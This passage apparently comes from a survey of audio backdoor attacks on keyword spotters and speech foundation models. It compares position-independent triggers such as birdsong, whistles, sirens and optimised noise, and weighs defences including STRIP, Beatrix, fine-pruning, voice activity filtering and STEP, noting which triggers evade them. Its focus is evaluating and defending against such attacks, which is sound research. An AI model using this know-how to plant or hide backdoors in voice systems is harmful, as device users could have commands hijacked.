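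TrojanRoom was tested with commands played through a loudspeaker in five rooms. On three networks that recognised ten commands, its average success rate was between 92.85% and 94.50%, and accuracy on other speech fell by two to three percentage points. The same study rebuilt the attack of Shi and colleagues with a 0.2-second trigger at random positions. That attack's success rate through the air ranged from 35% to 98% across six command and speaker models, so working at any position did not protect it from distortion by the room. When five volunteers spoke the commands from 1.5 metres away, TrojanRoom's average success rates on the command models ranged from 43.39% to 95.05%.

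On a stream, an echo has clear advantages over an added sound because every window that contains the word also contains its echo. There should therefore be enough windows to satisfy the smoothing, and the device should not report the original word first. However, the poisoned clips have silence before the word, while a window on a stream can begin with the echo of whatever came before it. This mismatch could matter in a room with long echoes and several people talking.

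TrojanRoom depends on where someone speaks instead of when. A backdoor put in a command model for one room worked only 36.7% to 68.8% of the time in another room of similar size and materials, and usually much less often in a different kind of room. Rearranging the furniture also greatly reduced its success rate. The rate dropped sharply in a few of the 41 positions tested, to as low as 63.4%, but was above 85% in nearly all the others. An attacker can check most of these conditions by visiting the room, but can't check in advance when a stranger will speak.

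### Measuring a backdoor on a stream

A proper test could use an existing backdoored model and the method that Reuter and colleagues use for ordinary wake words. They joined 297 recordings of "Hey Snips" and 1,000 other sentences into a continuous stream, and repeated this with examples from 100 speakers, for a total of 121.4 hours. The detector missed 1.7% of the wake words at one false alarm per hour, and 5.4% at 0.1 false alarms per hour.

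To test a backdoor, the researcher would add triggers at random moments, some over commands and some between them, and run a clean model on the same audio for comparison. When a trigger over a command activates the backdoor, the researcher should count cases where the device carried out only the attacker's command separately from cases where it also carried out the spoken one. The researcher should also report the hop, averaging time, threshold and rest period, since changing any of these could turn a success into a failure.

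To match detections to keywords, Sun and colleagues accept the first detection during the keyword or in the 0.2 seconds after it, and count any others as false alarms. That is too strict for matching detections to triggers with a one-second window. A 0.1-second birdsong that works only when it starts 0.05 seconds into the window can't cause a detection until 0.85 seconds after the song ends. Even the 0.75-second tolerance that Reuter and colleagues use, measured from the end of the song, would count this detection as one miss and one false alarm.

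Clean accuracy on clips gives almost no information about false alarms. With a hop of 0.1 seconds, the model classifies 36,000 windows an hour. A rate of 0.1 false alarms per hour is therefore one in 360,000 windows, if each false alarm comes from a single window. But the standard test set for the second version of Speech Commands, as Rybakov and colleagues use it, has only 4,890 clips. A backdoor could make a device respond wrongly several times a day without changing the accuracy on that set.

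The test audio therefore has to be long. If a model raises no false alarms in H hours, its true rate is below about 3/H per hour with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 takes at least 30 hours of audio. Alvarez and Park used about a thousand hours of speech without the keyword. At 0.1 false alarms per hour, their smallest model missed 1.52% of keywords in clean recordings and 35.32% in real voice queries. Testing a backdoor only on clean speech could also give misleading results.

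The test audio also has to contain sounds that resemble the trigger. Reuter and colleagues tested only on speech and expect fewer false alarms in everyday surroundings. A model with a birdsong backdoor could instead raise more, because a garden has more birdsong than speech recordings do. A useful measure would be how many more false alarms the backdoored model raises than the clean one during several hours of real birdsong.

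The model's score for every window would be worth saving along with the final detections. With a one-second window and a 0.1-second hop, each playing of a 0.1-second trigger gives scores at about 11 offsets, including those where the window's edge cuts off part of the trigger. A hundred playings at random moments would give about 1,100 scores over a 1.1-second range of offsets, or roughly one per millisecond. That would be enough to draw the curve A(τ) and find any gaps in it, whereas the birdsong experiment measured only six points.

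## Detection and removal when the trigger can be anywhere

A defender can disrupt a fixed-offset trigger by shifting every clip slightly before the model classifies it. If the attacker planted a birdsong at 0.05 seconds and the defender delays the clip by 0.1 seconds, the birdsong starts at 0.15 seconds, where the network never trained on it. The same shift should not affect a position-independent trigger, because it only moves the sound from one working offset to another.

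Nobody appears to have published a test of this defence on audio. Shi and colleagues came closest with their birdsong experiment, but they moved only the birdsong, whereas a defender has to move the birdsong and the speech together.

Standard training may also make the defender's task harder. It randomly shifts the audio by up to 0.1 seconds, which teaches the model to recognise a slightly moved word, but probably also a slightly moved trigger. If a defender then shifts the audio by an amount small enough to keep the speech recognisable, the backdoor may still work, while a larger shift lowers accuracy. Measuring attack success and clean accuracy at shifts from 0 to 0.3 seconds would show whether any shift stops the attack while keeping accuracy acceptable.

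Cropping removes sound as well as moving it. Cutting 0.1 seconds from each end of a one-second clip would always remove half of a 0.1-second birdsong trigger that starts at 0.05 seconds, but would cut into a randomly placed trigger of the same length only about 22% of the time.

The defender could also classify each clip at several time shifts and reject it if the prediction changes. This would probably catch a fixed-offset trigger, but it would miss a position-independent one, because the prediction would stay as stable as it does for a real word. Posterior smoothing already performs much the same check on a continuous stream.

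### Mixing the input with other speech

STRIP, short for strong intentional perturbation, mixes the incoming clip with many other clips, one at a time, and examines the model's scores for each mixture. A recording of "left" mixed with "yes" or "go" should make the model uncertain. If the recording contains a trigger for "stop", the model may answer "stop" confidently whatever the defender adds. The defender measures this with the average entropy over N mixtures,

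H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ y(n, i) log₂ y(n, i)

where y(n, i) is the score of class i for mixture n. An even split between two words gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a ten-class model gives one word 0.99 and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.11. STRIP flags a clip when H is below a threshold that the defender sets using clean clips.

The trigger stays at its original offset in every mixture, so the defender doesn't need to know where it is. The offset still affects how much speech covers the trigger. The words the defender adds are mostly near the middle of the clip, like the original word, so a trigger in the middle is overlapped by two words, while one at the start stays fairly exposed.

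Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adapted STRIP to keyword spotters by mixing in each overlaid clip at a fixed 10 decibels below the input. On Speech Commands, they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of clean clips. For a convolutional network, the detector missed 1.5% of clips whose trigger was an environmental sound, such as a whistle, and 0.7% of those with a 6 kHz tone. For an LSTM, it missed 16.1% and 9.95%. Allowing 5% of clean clips to be flagged reduced the LSTM figures to 6.5% and 5.2%. Xin and Lv assume that the attacker can put the trigger anywhere, but they don't report any comparison of positions.

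Lan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how trigger position affects defences. They tested STRIP and two other defences against their optimised trigger, FlowMur, and against the whistle attack with fixed and random placement.

| Defence | Whistle, fixed offset | Whistle, random offsets | FlowMur |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Beatrix | Detected | Detected | Detected on football keywords, missed on Speech Commands |
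| Fine-pruning | Attack weakened before accuracy fell | Attack weakened before accuracy fell | Accuracy fell before the attack weakened |

They give two reasons why STRIP missed FlowMur. A trigger with a varying position is more likely to overlap with speech, which distorts it, and a quiet trigger is easily disturbed by whatever the defender adds. The first reason can't be enough, because STRIP detected the randomly placed whistle. Loudness seems more important, because FlowMur's trigger was much less noticeable than the whistle. The two could also act together, since a loud whistle may survive an overlap that drowns out a quieter sound. Testing FlowMur with a louder trigger, and separately at a fixed offset, would help distinguish the effect of loudness from that of position.

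The whistle comparison also has limits. The whistle was too long to move far within a clip, so the result is weak evidence about a trigger as short as the birdsong. Lan and colleagues don't say whether the STRIP test included the many clips on which the random whistle failed, and there is no reason to expect the model to be unusually confident about those.

STRIP might do better against FlowMur in a real attack than it did on prepared clips. It works by detecting triggers that survive mixing with other audio, and the trigger in the live-speech test should survive more easily because it was about as loud as the speech. Lan and colleagues don't report running STRIP on the live recordings.

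### Looking inside the model

Beatrix compares the model's internal representations of incoming clips with those of clean clips. Even if the model labels both a real "stop" and a "left" with a trigger as "stop", their representations in its intermediate layers may differ. Beatrix makes such differences easier to find with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of internal features occur together. It then gives each class an anomaly index. Lan and colleagues treated an index above e², about 7.4, as a sign of a backdoor.

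Lan and colleagues expect this method to cope with varying positions because it doesn't assume that every poisoned input carries an identical trigger. It succeeded against both whistle attacks, which fits that view, but it failed against FlowMur on one of two datasets, so it isn't reliable. This may be because FlowMur optimises its trigger to resemble the target class, which could make the internal representations differ less. But that applies to both datasets and doesn't explain why the results differed.

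Fine-pruning tries to remove the backdoor instead of detecting the trigger. The defender runs clean clips through the network, ranks its neurons by how active they are, and removes the least active first. Any neurons that respond mainly to the trigger should be among the first removed. Fine-pruning worked against both whistle attacks. With FlowMur, once the defender had removed more than half the neurons, clean accuracy fell before the attack success rate did. The trigger may rely on many of the same neurons as the target word, in which case removing the backdoor would also damage recognition of that word.

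Placing the whistle at random positions therefore did not obviously protect it from any of the three defences. FlowMur's advantage seems to come more from the optimised, quieter sound than from its varying position.

There is less evidence about the jointly trained trigger. According to the FlowMur paper by Lan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues tested it only against fine-pruning, which it resisted at least partially. Zhang and colleagues report that their inaudible trigger, also optimised for uncertain timing, bypassed both learning-based and audio-processing defences.

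### Removing everything that isn't speech

Voice activity detection can filter out non-speech sounds before they reach the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) tested this on a small version of the transcription model Whisper. They planted backdoors that made the model write a command such as "shut down" when it received a particular sound. The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and shorter and longer versions of a forklift's reversing alarm. In the poisoned recordings, the trigger always came immediately before or after the speech.

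The filter, Silero VAD, divides the audio into chunks of 512 or 1,024 samples, which last 32 or 64 milliseconds, and scores each chunk by how likely it is to contain speech. The program discards chunks below a threshold and joins the rest. Bartolini and colleagues found that turning the volume down before scoring made non-speech sounds easier to reject, so they did that and restored the volume afterwards.

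The filter almost completely stopped the finger snap and the hydraulic lift in most conditions. The horn and the alarms were harder to remove when they came after the speech or played over background talk. The worst case was a horn after speech, where the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suggest that this happens because each chunk's score depends partly on the chunks before it, so a short sound after a long sentence can still pass as speech.

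A trigger that overlaps a word is harder to remove, because the filter has to keep the chunk to keep the word. Suppose a half-second word is in the middle of a one-second clip. A 0.1-second trigger at a random offset lies entirely outside the word only a third of the time, and entirely within it 44% of the time. A half-second trigger like FlowMur's always overlaps the word, so even a filter that removed everything outside the word would leave three quarters of the trigger in place on average.

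The filter is therefore weakest when the trigger overlaps the spoken word, which is the best position for replacing a command on a stream. It is more useful against a trigger played in silence, or one that lands in a pause because the attacker mistimed it.

Joining the remaining chunks also shifts everything after a deleted section earlier. This might break a fixed-offset trigger, but it could also move the keyword away from the part of the window where it usually appears in the training data. Replacing deleted chunks with silence would preserve the timing. With some settings, the filter also raised Whisper's word error rate on ordinary speech from about 1% to as much as 9.5%.

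*You Are the Trigger* says the filter worked because the triggers were unrelated to speech. Some triggers change the speaker's voice instead of adding a separate sound. The change lasts as long as the speech does, so deleting the silence around the speech doesn't remove it.

Xin and Lv instead remove the trigger by frequency. Their program divides the sound into small blocks of time and frequency, and a neural network selects the blocks to keep. The network processes five neighbouring frames at a time, so it should recognise the same trigger early or late in the clip, at least when speech doesn't cover it. They don't report testing this either.

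On a convolutional keyword spotter trained on Speech Commands, the method reduced the attack's success rate to 2.7% for the 6 kHz tone and 4.1% for the environmental sound. The model then recognised 94% and 87% of the original words, respectively. With random noise as the trigger, it recognised only 61%, because the noise shared more frequencies with the speech. FlowMur's trigger is also a kind of noise, so removing it might damage the speech in the same way.

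### Combining two kinds of disturbance

STEP, a detector that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, looks for two signs of a trigger. The first, which STRIP also uses, is that the model's output stays the same when other speech should change it. The second is that the output changes after a minor disturbance, for example when a little noise or echo disrupts the trigger but leaves the word intact.

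For each input, STEP makes 15 mixtures with other speech and 11 versions with different acoustic distortions, including noise, echoes, filtering and changes of speed. It records only whether the model's answer changes, so unlike STRIP, it doesn't need the model's posteriors or any other internal information. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean recordings score the two sets of results, and STEP combines the scores.

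Wang and colleagues report the area under the detection curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random triggered input gets a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. They also report the equal error rate, which is the rate of missed triggers and of false flags at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

| Task and model | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition, x-vector network | 97.92% | 4.54% |
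| Speech Commands, x-vector network | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| Speech Commands, convolutional network | 92.6% | 10.6% |
| Speech Commands, recurrent network | 91.5% | 11.7% |

These are averages over seven attacks, which don't include FlowMur, Shi and colleagues' attack or FAB, the foundation-model backdoor. Three of the seven add a sound (a tone, an ultrasonic tone or an everyday sound), but Wang and colleagues don't report varying when it starts. Three others transform the whole recording, as a room's echo does, so they have no start time to vary. The results therefore don't show how well STEP detects an added trigger that can start anywhere.

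FlowMur would be an especially useful test of STEP because it may weaken both signs that STEP looks for. Its quiet trigger evaded STRIP, and Lan and colleagues designed it to withstand background noise. Shi and colleagues likewise simulated room echoes during training. Wang and colleagues argue that it is hard to hide both signs at once, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion will also tend to dominate the mixtures. They leave attacks designed to evade STEP to future work.

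Wang and colleagues also tested NEO, a method that replaces random 100-millisecond sections of the audio with noise. This could work on a trigger at an unknown position, because one of the replaced sections may cover it. In their speaker-recognition test, NEO did no better than chance on any of the seven attacks. They explain that replacing one section can't remove a trigger that affects the whole recording, but that doesn't obviously explain why NEO also failed on triggers that are added sounds. With only ten random sections per recording, it may have missed short triggers, and a longer trigger could survive the loss of a tenth of a second.

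STEP requires 26 extra classifications per input, so running it on every window of a stream would take a lot of computation. It would also raise far too many false alarms. If its 10.6% false-flag rate on the test clips also held for background sound, a 0.1-second hop would produce about 3,800 false alarms an hour. Running STEP only after the keyword spotter has reported a command makes more sense.

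### Retraining a backdoored foundation model

Yun and colleagues tested three defences against FAB, whose siren can start anywhere in the audio and destroys the information in the speech. Two of the defences performed poorly. The tests covered only transcription, so the defences' effect on keyword spotting is unknown.

| Defence | Share removed | Word error rate, no siren | Word error rate, siren |
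|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |
| Deleting input frames | 20% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| Deleting input frames | 40% | 83.2% | 99.7% |

Deleting frames without knowing where the siren is also deletes speech. Even with 40% of the frames deleted, enough of the siren probably remains to activate the backdoor.

Extensive fine-tuning worked much better than a short adaptation with 10 hours of labelled speech. Yun and colleagues retrained the whole model with up to 100 hours, and with at least 80 hours, the word error rate with the siren fell below 20%. This took about 12.8 times as long as their normal training. When the attacker used 200 hours of audio to plant the backdoor instead of 100, the attack regained some of its strength, but only against retraining with up to 60 hours.

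A developer who builds a keyword spotter usually keeps the foundation model's weights fixed, so normal adaptation doesn't provide this protection. There may also be too little data, since all the clips in the second version of Speech Commands add up to at most 29 hours. Removing the backdoor may take less data for keyword spotting than for transcription, but Yun and colleagues didn't test that.

### What a buyer can check

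A buyer who has only the finished product can play likely triggers over spoken commands and check whether different words start to produce the same answer. A position-independent trigger is easier to find this way than a fixed one. If a birdsong works only within 0.025 seconds of one offset, about one in eighteen randomly timed plays activates it, so the buyer would need about 53 plays for a 95% chance of finding it. If the trigger works 90% of the time at any offset, two plays give a 99% chance.

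Choosing which sounds to test is difficult. Sirens, barks, whistles, birdsong and steady tones are sensible candidates because researchers have used them as triggers, but a backdoor planted with one siren recording may not respond to another. Nobody can guess an optimised noise like FlowMur's. Testing a model from an independent source with the same sounds provides a useful comparison, since a loud siren causes some errors in any keyword spotter.

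A buyer with access to the weights can try fine-pruning, but FlowMur shows that a backdoor may survive it. If the product uses a foundation model, the buyer can ask where the developer got it and whether the file matches the original publisher's. This check guards against the attack in FAB, where the attacker uploads an altered copy of the model.

The buyer can add a check whenever the device detects a command that could do serious harm, such as unlocking a door. The check could be STRIP if the product reveals its scores, or STEP if it reveals only the chosen word. At the error rates Wang and colleagues found for convolutional keyword spotters, STEP would wrongly flag about one genuine command in ten. Those errors would be tolerable if the user could confirm flagged commands on a phone or keypad, and an attacker couldn't confirm them by playing a sound through a loudspeaker.
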